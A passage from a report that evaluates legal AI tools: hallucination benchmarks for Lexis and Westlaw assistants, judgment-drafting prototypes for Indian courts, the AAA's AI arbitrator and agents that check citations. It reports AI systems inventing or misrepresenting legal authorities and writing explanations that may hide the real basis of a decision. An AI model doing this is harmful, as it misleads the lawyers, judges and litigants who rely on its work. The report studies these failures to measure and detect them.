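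Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though it cited three of its own articles that all discuss the end of *Casey*, including one that mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Lexis+ AI made a similar error about traffic stops. It described an older California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identity papers, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned that rule. In both examples, a lawyer who read the cited sources would have found the problem quickly.

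The *Casey* answer from Lexis+ AI came from a trial run before the main test, so it does not count towards the 17%.

### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. In a statement carried by infoDOCKET, the company then complained that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added a fair criticism, that the researchers had quoted the "nearly zero" remark against a product it did not refer to. Thomson Reuters then provided access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

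Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded on Thomson Reuters' blog that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that the company rarely or never sees from customers.

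Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say they were not estimating how often the tools fail in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as the advertising claimed, and a rate of 17% on any reasonable set of questions is enough to show that it had not. Hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, which are fairly ordinary. Thomson Reuters' figure is more relevant to a lawyer with a routine question, but the company did not publish the questions behind it, so outsiders cannot check it.

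In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis defended a narrower claim, saying it had promised real linked citations, not perfection. The *Casey* answer was a success by that standard.

The sharper disagreement is about how much harm a wrong reference does in an otherwise correct answer. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that it does little, because a researcher who reads the cited case will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Which view is right depends on whether lawyers read the cited cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had asked an AI tool about temporary insanity in Missouri, read the case it cited, and found that the tool had misdescribed it. But according to *Commit or Abstain?*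 (2026), someone who wrote filings that came before a federal court in October 2026 had relied on statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool and admitted not checking them.

Dahn concedes that when an answer is entirely wrong, reading the cited sources does not always reveal it, and that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. The citations are therefore less useful than advertised, serving mainly to show the lawyer where to start reading.

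The study has limits beyond its choice of questions. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they partly inferred the causes of the errors. Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the test, and LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards. The researchers also counted every overruled case as a failure, although a lawyer may find such a case a useful starting point.

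### What happens without retrieval

Retrieval still helps a great deal, as tests without it show. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned 1,000 American judicial opinions into research questions and asked 21 language models to name the cases that the court had cited in each. The models had to answer from memory, without search.

The score is F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a court cited ten cases and a model names five, one of which the court cited. The model's precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1/10, so F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.13, or 13 out of 100. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 6.80. When the researchers supplied some of the court's citations and asked for the rest, the best score was 6.35.

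For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case instead of expressing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that telling the models to express uncertainty reduced the number of confident wrong answers but did not produce more correct ones.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. A model gets no credit for citing a real and relevant case that the court did not cite, and the standard instructions told the models to list citations directly, which did not encourage them to express doubt. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

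A newer experiment avoids most of these objections. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models released between February and June 2026 the same 413 research questions with and without search tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly with the tools and 8.7% without. Every model did better with tools than any model did without them. Much of these systems' apparent legal knowledge is evidently the ability to find and read the law.

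### Tests of newer tools

The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are out of date. LexisNexis has since introduced an assistant called Protégé, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its CoCounsel assistant in August 2025. Independent evidence about these newer products is patchy, partly because the companies decide who may test them.

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a comparison of three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. All answered the same 200 questions about American law, one of which Vals AI later discarded. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and clarity 10%.

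The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the specialist tools both scored 80%, but the specialist tools scored six points higher on average for their sources. This is some evidence that a dedicated legal database improves the citations more than it improves the answers.

The authoritativeness score is easier to satisfy than the Stanford definition of groundedness. An answer can earn two of three points even if its sources include nonbinding court decisions or law that a legislature has since amended or replaced. Magesh and colleagues would have called many such answers hallucinations. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removed a difficulty the Stanford questions were meant to test. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores fell by 14 points on average.

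The Vals AI results include no LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI also had a commercial relationship with at least one of the remaining companies. An average that includes only tools whose makers accepted publication probably overstates how good legal AI tools are in general.

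Another Stanford group tested newer tools from both market leaders on the narrower task of surveying the law of all fifty states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to Westlaw's survey tool and to Protégé within Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Protégé 64%.

Westlaw's tool erred mainly by reporting laws wrongly, and Protégé by missing them. Westlaw's found 91% of the state laws it should have found, but half of the laws it reported did not exist or did not do what it claimed. One question asked which states may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting money from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, the tool answered yes and cited provisions on food stamps and child support that give no such power. Protégé was right about 69% of the laws it reported but found only 29% of those it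 should have. It also changed half of its answers when Afane and colleagues repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

A research system called STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83% on the full set. It processes statutes together with their definitions and cross-references, and takes far longer. But it still reported a Michigan formula as current when the formula applies only to claims from before October 2000. The old rule is still printed in the state's code, much as *Casey* is still printed in the law reports.

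The answer key also contained errors. It came from a survey that government lawyers had spent six months compiling. When the researchers checked 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the key marked wrong, 135 turned out to be right, and correcting these raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not check all the commercial tools' answers this way, so the 58% and 64% are probably a little too low, though only five of 47 such answers sampled from Westlaw's tool turned out to be right. Westlaw's tool also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it.

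The best recent evidence on open research questions comes from *Legal Research Bench*, which tested general-purpose models with web and case-law search but no Lexis or Westlaw product. Drozdov and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it met every item on a list written by practising lawyers and its links led to the authorities it claimed. This standard is severe. If each list had nine items, which is about the average, a model that met each item 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the questions. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%.

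Still, the failures were often serious, with 29.5% of answers across all the models missing a point the lawyers considered central. The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 29.9% on the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which suggests that models able to look up later cases can avoid many errors like the *Casey* one. In 4.3% of attempts, the answer met every item on the list and failed only because of a bad link.

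Newer models have improved on this. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Vals AI's undated *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard, with 55.77%. That equals 116 out of 208, the size of Vals AI's held-out test set, so the score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 42.9%.

Thomson Reuters has built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. The company chose the tasks and the standard, as it had for the 90% figure in 2024.

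No independent researchers appear to have repeated the 2024 Stanford test on the current Westlaw and Lexis assistants, so a lawyer who pays for one of them cannot know whether its citations now support its answers more than 65% of the time. These tests also would not detect post-rationalization, because they grade only the finished answer.

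## AI systems that draft reasoned decisions

Unlike the research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell, some AI systems draft the decision in a case. They read the papers and write a decision with reasons, ready for a judge or arbitrator to sign. Researchers have published several prototypes for Indian courts, which have more than 51 million pending cases according to *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026). The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers private disputes, has offered such a system to paying parties since November 2025.

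Language models easily produce text that looks like a judgment. It is much harder to show that the text states the law correctly, or that the decision depended on that law.

### Giving a model the court's own sources

*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on appeals to the Supreme Court of India. The model predicted whether the court had allowed the appeal at least in part or rejected it, and then justified its answer. It received either only the facts of the case or a summary of the whole judgment. The researchers could add the statutes and precedents that the court had cited to either input.

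Legal experts rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. These are the results for appeals with a single outcome:

| What the model received | Correct outcome | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 50.6% | 3.9 |
| Summary of the judgment | 62.3% | 5.2 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.1% | 5.5 |
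| Summary and precedents | 61.7% | 4.6 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 64.7% | 5.4 |

Nigam and colleagues conclude that adding legal sources significantly improves both the predictions and the explanations. The table supports this for statutes added to a summary. But the summaries were generated from finished judgments, using a prompt to include the court's ruling. If the summaries included it, the model was given the ruling it was supposed to predict, so 67% is a poor score.

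The runs that started from the facts are closer to what a judge does in an undecided case. In those runs, the model did about as well as a coin toss, whether or not it was given the law. The added statutes and precedents were the ones the court had relied on, so a bad search cannot explain the result. The experts also liked the explanations less when the model had the law.

One example in the paper suggests what went wrong. The case concerned a deed by which members of a Hindu family gave up their rights in family property. When the model received the precedents, it first discussed the deed, then stated that the respondents had no right to be appointed from a 1987 selection list, a point that must have come from an employment case among the precedents. When the model received the statutes as well, it gave the decision as "Rejected" but then explained why the appeal "is accepted". It also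 mentioned a ruling on transparency in elections, which it said was not directly related to the case.

The contradiction may have arisen partly because Nigam and colleagues told the model to write its prediction before its explanation. Language models write from beginning to end, so every explanation was a post-rationalization in the sense that it could not affect the prediction, although the sources in the input could.

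The researchers also tried adding the three earlier cases that a search ranked as most similar. Their accuracy figures for this variant are the same as those for cited precedents, but with the values for single-outcome and mixed-outcome appeals swapped. This looks like a copying error, so the figures are hard to use.

### Training a model on bail law

A model might make better use of statutes if it were trained on them. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IBPS* on bail decisions in India, where more than 75% of prisoners have not yet been convicted. They collected 150,430 bail judgments from five High Courts and trained two versions of Phi-4, a compact language model from Microsoft. One version was trained on the details of past cases, and the other on those details plus the text of the statutes involved. They then tested both versions and the original model, with and without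 statutes in the input.

| Training | Correct without statutes in the input | Correct with statutes in the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33% |
| Case details | 65% | 71% |
| Case details and statutes | 79% | 73% |

Supplying the statutes made the untrained model worse. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the long provisions distracted it. A score of 33% on a yes-or-no question is well below chance, so the model probably tended to refuse bail or often failed to give a usable answer. The statutes helped the version trained only on cases but lowered the accuracy of the version already trained on the statutes. So a supplier can't assume that retrieval will improve a drafting system, and would have to test each version with and without it.

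Indian courts granted 76.7% of the regular bail applications in the dataset and 72.9% of the applications for anticipatory bail, which people seek before an arrest. A program that granted every application would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time. If the test cases had a similar mix, only the version that scored 79% did better, by a few percentage points.

Srivastava and colleagues report that this version often cited the relevant sections and applied them to the facts. They also say they had a language model grade the explanations for accuracy, completeness and clarity, but the only scores they publish for the explanations measure similarity to reference texts. On one measure of word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.29. The trained model had clearly learned to write more like an Indian court, but a similarity score can stay high even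 if the model names the correct act and cites the wrong section of it.

The score also would not reveal a hidden reason for the outcome. In the dataset, applicants aged 65 and over got bail 84.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30. A model trained on these outcomes could learn to favour older applicants while writing only about the seriousness of the offence, and its text would still resemble the reference.

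### What three advocates rated

Nair and Anish asked practising lawyers to judge the reasons instead. Their system, Vichara, works through the document of an appeal in stages:

1. It labels each sentence by its function, such as stating facts, citing a precedent or giving a ruling.
2. It uses the factual sentences to identify the parties and what each of them wants.
3. It extracts "decision points", each of which records an issue, who decided it, the outcome and usually the reasoning.
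4. It keeps the points decided by the court that is hearing the appeal, adds that court's final ruling sentence, and summarises the ruling.
5. It compares the ruling with what the appellant wanted, and predicts whether the appeal succeeded.
6. It writes an explanation under five headings: facts, issues, applicable law and precedents, reasoning, and conclusion.

The format is essentially IRAC with the facts added. Three advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four language models for clarity, linking and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Clarity meant how well the explanation was written and organised, linking meant how well it connected the facts and reasoning to the predicted outcome, and usefulness meant how much it would help a legal professional. The table also shows how often each model predicted the outcome correctly on a larger set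 of 3,044 appeals.

| Model | Correct outcome | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The advocates largely agreed in their ratings, with a kappa between 0.63 and 0.70 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The ratings are therefore good evidence of what lawyers find clear and well argued.

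The advocates' ratings are weaker evidence of correctness. Mistral predicted the outcome least accurately, yet its explanations ranked second on all three scales. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 for linking, so it lost about three points across 75 ratings. If the 25 appeals were typical, it got the outcome wrong in four or five of them, and the advocates must have given those explanations nearly full marks too. That would be consistent with their instructions to rate how well the reasons supported the predicted outcome, since a persuasive argument for the wrong result deserves a 5 on that scale.

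The instructions also did not tell the advocates to check whether the cited law existed, was in force or supported the claim. The advocates had the case documents, so they may have marked down errors they noticed. Some evidence suggests that accuracy affected their scores. When Nair and Anish removed the stage that extracts decision points, the share of correct outcomes in a smaller set of cases fell from 80.4% to 71.7%, and the average linking score fell from 4.96 to 4.10. But removing that stage could have made the explanations vaguer as well as less accurate.

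Ratings like these measure plausibility and legal form, and they cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Vichara predicts the outcome first, then uses that prediction as one of the inputs when it writes the explanation. An advocate reading the finished text cannot tell what explanation the system would have written if it had predicted the opposite.

A further difficulty is that Vichara works from the deciding court's own findings, which a judge with an undecided appeal would not have. Its explanation is therefore largely a summary of reasons that a judge has already given. The high ratings show that GPT-4o mini could summarise a judgment in a form that lawyers like.

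Human ratings are still more informative than automatic ones. Most of the similarity measures ranked Qwen first, but the advocates placed it last or nearly last on every scale. Srivastava and colleagues reported the same kind of measures for bail. The experts in the NyayaRAG study had the more demanding task of rating factual accuracy and legal relevance, and they gave the best variant only 5.5 out of 10.

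All three prototypes used small or inexpensive models that are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Stronger models would probably confuse precedents less often, but they would also write more convincingly, which would make ratings of clarity and linking even less useful for finding the remaining errors.

### An AI arbitrator in use

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The decision, called an award, is normally binding, and courts generally do not correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law. An error the arbitrator misses during review may therefore be permanent.

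The American Arbitration Association (AAA) first offered its AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system now also takes two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Both sides have to agree to use it, and the claimant pays $2,500.

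The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describe the procedure:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authority.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI produces an account of the whole case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on it.
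4. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasoning.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, and signs the award.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", while the AAA's product page describes the AI mainly as a tool for analysis and summaries. The two descriptions are compatible, but a preliminary decision, unlike a summary, gives the human arbitrator a result to accept or reject.

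Under the rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions, which can include legal authority. This should make invented cases easier to catch, because the arbitrator can be suspicious of any authority in the draft that neither side submitted. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* adds that the draft cites the record, meaning the documents in the case.

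The same restriction can leave relevant law out of the award. If a builder without a lawyer misses the leading case on defective work, and the other side prefers not to mention it, the award may omit it too and so fail the condition that a good justification answers contrary authority. A party could also submit an invented case, which the system would then treat as a legitimate source. The rules require parties to be honest, but they do not specifically assign anyone to check the parties' citations. The human arbitrator is responsible for finding mistakes in the draft.

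The parties can help catch a different kind of error, misread facts. They see the summaries of their claims, evidence and legal authority, so a contractor, for example, can point out that the AI has confused the date of an invoice with the date of delivery. Misread facts also caused errors in the coded Article 6 tool and the Dutch insolvency program, and a check by the parties could catch many such mistakes.

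The parties do not see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award. Judges don't show parties their drafts either, for good reasons such as letting a judge change her mind freely, but here the losing party cannot compare the signed award with the draft to see what the human arbitrator contributed. The arbitration rules also forbid the parties to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses in a lawsuit about the case, and the AAA keeps awards confidential. A party who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft unread would have little evidence except the text of the award.

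The AAA's product page advertises decisions that arrive 20 to 25% sooner and cost 35 to 45% less. *International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a more ambitious AAA projection of 30 to 45 days for a typical low-value case, down from 60 to 75, which would cut the time by at least 40%. The product page has no figures on how often drafts contain legal errors or how often arbitrators change the result. The launch announcement says the narrow start allowed the AAA to test the system's accuracy, but it does not give the results. Another law firm, Travers Smith, remarks that parties would be interested to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case.

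### The case for drafted decisions

The most obvious reason to want AI systems that draft decisions is to reduce delay. Srivastava and colleagues report that the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir took a median of 156 days to dispose of a bail application. In the cases where they could calculate time in custody, the accused had been held for a median of 100 days before the bail decision. A draft that let a judge release someone three months earlier would be worth having, even if its reasoning were ordinary.

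Cost matters more in commercial disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. A subcontractor owed $20,000 may not be able to afford a conventional arbitration, and would then get no decision.

Drafting systems could also give reasons to parties who now receive few. Srivastava and colleagues had to discard bail orders from their data when the orders recorded only whether the court had granted or refused bail. A person refused bail without reasons does not know which fact to address in the next application. Even a short draft naming the statutory test and the deciding fact would be an improvement, if a judge had checked both.

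Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. A single system applies the same instructions to every case, which should reduce the differences between judges, but it also repeats its mistakes. If it misapplies a rule about notice in construction contracts, every builder whose case depends on notice may lose, whereas different arbitrators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. Training on past decisions can also carry their inconsistencies into the system.

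### Reviewing a finished draft

The value of human review depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who starts from a blank page has to find the reasons for the result, while one who starts from a fluent draft can look for reasons to disagree with it and may stop when nothing seems obviously wrong. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument about how writing disciplines the decision-maker also applies to arbitrators.

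In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by an arbitrator who had not checked the output of an AI tool. Its *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026) concerned an August 2025 award in a dispute between Santé Québec, a public health body, and an association of residential care providers. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning, and reports that the tool had invented every legal citation. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* describes the authorities as invented and irrelevant, which leaves open whether a few were real but irrelevant.

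According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court found that the false authorities were central to the reasoning, and that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision and failed to verify the outcome. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It held that people who decide cases have stricter duties when they use AI than the lawyers who argue them, because a decision's legitimacy comes from the decision-maker's own reasoning, which an outside rationalization cannot replace. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator.

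A single case does not show how often reviewers fail. This one came to light because anyone can look up a citation and find that the cited case does not exist, but many failures would not be exposed that way. If the tool had cited real cases, applied them slightly wrongly and reached a defensible result, the arbitrator could have delegated just as much of the decision without leaving any evidence of it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI in an award without obvious hallucinations.

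The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* names invented citations and unsupported conclusions as risks that a responsible system must guard against. The AAA's restriction on sources, its trained arbitrators and its separate review of the key issues all make a repeat of the Quebec award less likely. Unsupported conclusions are harder to catch than invented citations. An arbitrator can confirm in a minute that a case is in the file, but must read it and think about the facts to decide whether it supports the draft, which takes up some of the time the system is meant to save. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the AAA extends the time in exceptional circumstances.

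Whether review is good enough also depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose, for illustration, that an arbitrator working alone would get 8 cases in 100 wrong, and that the AI's drafts are wrong in 15. The reviewed awards will be better than the arbitrator's own only if the reviewer corrects at least 8 more drafts than they spoil, for example by correcting 10 of the 15 bad drafts and spoiling no more than 2 good ones. If the drafts are wrong in only 5 cases, the parties would be better off than with the arbitrator alone even if the reviewer changed nothing. In that case, an arbitrator who sometimes overrules the draft to show independence might do more harm than good.

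An organisation that runs such a system could measure this by asking some arbitrators to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's analysis, then counting how often they abandon it after reading the draft and how often they were right to. It could also give arbitrators in training a few drafts with deliberate legal errors and publish the share of errors they catch.

Human approval may be necessary even if the drafts are very accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a legal scholar who doubts that American courts would enforce an award under the federal arbitration statute if no human had signed off on it. A signature would meet that objection even if the signer had not read the cited cases.

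## Testing whether AI can check legal citations

An arbitrator or judge who is short of time could have software check a draft's citations first. The hard part is checking that each case supports what the draft says about it. Three experiments from 2026 tested language models on this task, each giving them more help than the last. In the first, the models had to find the cited cases themselves, and most of their warnings were false alarms. The second supplied the cited page. The third supplied the whole decision, and the best model was right 97% of the time.

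A sound citation may still be a post-rationalization, which a checker of this kind cannot detect.

### How often chatbots invent cases

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, began by measuring how much work a checker would have. They collected court filings with AI-invented citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced similar documents, such as an objection to a ruling that a poor litigant must pay court fees. They gave the prompts to eight models, each of which had been the free default in ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a non-profit.

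About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The data end there and don't cover the models that ChatGPT users have now.

These rates are lower bounds because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. They counted a real case as sound even if it was cited for a point it did not support. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. An obscure case may fit the facts better than a landmark, but a judge is more likely to have to look it up.

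Misrepresented authority is also common in real court matters involving AI hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker listed 2,203 such matters by 19 October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

### An agent that looks up citations

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types and planted errors of each type in genuine briefs. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with a chatbot, and altered half of the excerpts. They added 300 short statements by a language model about what a case decided. They checked these statements against Westlaw and found that 42 were right. They kept 390 of the 1,300 items for testing.

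The checker was an agent, a language model that uses tools and chooses its own next step. It listed every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it could look up a reference, search CourtListener or the web, open a decision, or search inside one. It had up to 30 steps, after which it had to name the passages it considered wrong.

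With GPT-5, a model from August 2025, the agent had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it flagged 84.4% of the wrong passages. Its F1 was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that are right, so one can work backwards to the precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

Liu and colleagues report the same figure, 40.8%. For every 100 wrong passages, the agent would flag about 207 passages, 84 of them wrong and 123 fine. The scoring counts passages, such as a reference or a quotation, so one citation can produce more than one flag.

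Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model running in Anthropic's agent software Claude Code, did better overall, with a recall of 62.8%, a precision of 76.1% and an F1 of 68.8%. For every 100 wrong passages, it would flag about 83 passages, and only about 20 of those flags would be false alarms. A law clerk with time to check one important brief carefully might still prefer GPT-5, which missed fewer errors, but a court that screened every filing would probably soon stop reading GPT-5's warnings because of its false alarms.

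The table gives an example of each type of error and the share that each agent caught.

| Type of error | Planted example | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A reference to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson*, with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
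| Wrong pinpoint | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | A rule about "any private policies", where the brief had said "these rules" | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers cited the invented cases to series of law reports that do not exist. A chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series, which takes a proper search to expose. The planted errors also included no overruled cases and no cases from courts without authority over the dispute, although a good citation must avoid both. CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law, so the agent could not easily have checked for overruled cases.

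The precision figures probably also overstate the agents' ability. Among the 300 machine-written statements, 258 were wrong, so a checker that flagged all of them would have been right 86% of the time. On the genuine briefs alone, GPT-5's precision was presumably below 40.8%. Across the whole collection, about one citation in four contained an error, far more than one would expect in a competent lawyer's brief.

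But some apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. The agent found more than ten slips that human lawyers had made years earlier, including a brief that quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers corrected their answer key accordingly.

Many of the misses came from inefficient checking. In over a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-5 ran out of steps before it had checked the citation, and in 39.7% of excerpts it looked up the same reference more than once. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts contained at most two citations. The longest brief in the collection contained over 1,000 citations.

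Without tools, GPT-5 still caught 58.2% of the errors, with a precision of 36.9%. Recognising a bad citation from memory is evidently easier than producing a correct one. Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, which scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling the cases a court had cited but from about 40 to 96 at checking citations and case references. But a tiny model that scored 0.06 at recall beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both checking tasks, so a high score may reflect a tendency to call citations wrong more than knowledge of the cases.

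### Cases the checker cannot open

American judgments are public documents, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial databases may charge up to $100 per search. The page numbers that lawyers cite often come from commercial publishers, and free copies may lack them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

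This only partly explains why the agents did so badly on wrong pinpoints, because GPT-5 caught about half of them using the same free database in which Claude Opus 4.8 caught almost none. GPT-5 sometimes found missing page numbers elsewhere. When CourtListener's copy of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* had none, the agent searched the web for the quoted phrases, found other documents that gave the pages, and correctly did not flag the citation. Claude may have accepted page numbers it could not check, which would also fit its higher precision.

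The models sometimes flagged genuine citations as false when a CourtListener search did not find them. The test set contained 132 such citations, many of them missing because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%. Claude often searched for the decision itself instead of its number, which is a sensible way to confirm that a case exists but leaves the number unchecked.

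The burden of checking citations falls hardest on people without lawyers, who are among the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have a Westlaw subscription. Checking is easier in Canada than in the United States because the free database CanLII covers every Canadian court and is generally complete for decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal remarked that finding out whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

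Gaps in a database can also distort research on AI. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Pixtral Large, Nova Pro and Nova Lite. A program checked each legal code article the models cited against a database of citations from court decisions. If the article wasn't in the database, the program counted it as a hallucination. With a database of about 467,000 citations, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinations. Ten weeks later the database had grown to 331 million citations, and the figure for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

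The smaller database held about one citation for every 700 in the larger one. If it were a random sample, the chance that it contained an article that courts had cited *k* times would be

1 − (699/700)ᵏ

An article with 1,000 citations would have had a 76% chance of appearing in the smaller database, and one with 100 citations only a 13% chance. The reported rate of invented articles was therefore a measure of how often courts cite an article. One answer about customs offences cited the six consecutive articles that make up the Customs Code's chapter on that subject. It scored zero because the smaller database contained none of them.

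Ovcharov first published the higher range as a hallucination rate. The range looked believable partly because the Stanford group had reported 17% to 33% for American research tools. He had also checked 54 flagged citations from a separate system with its own search, and all were real articles. He took this as a sign that the method was cautious, but later concluded that the flags had contained no information.

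The larger database flagged only four different articles. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, which may have been repealed, because a lookup cannot distinguish a repealed article from an invented one. So few errors remained that 100 questions were not enough to rank the four models. The study covers only statutes, but Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law, where databases have more gaps.

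### The right case but the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave the model the source, so access was not a problem. Each item contained a paragraph from an American court opinion or brief, with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page. If the citation gave no page, the model received the whole decision. The model then had to say whether the source supported the claim and why.

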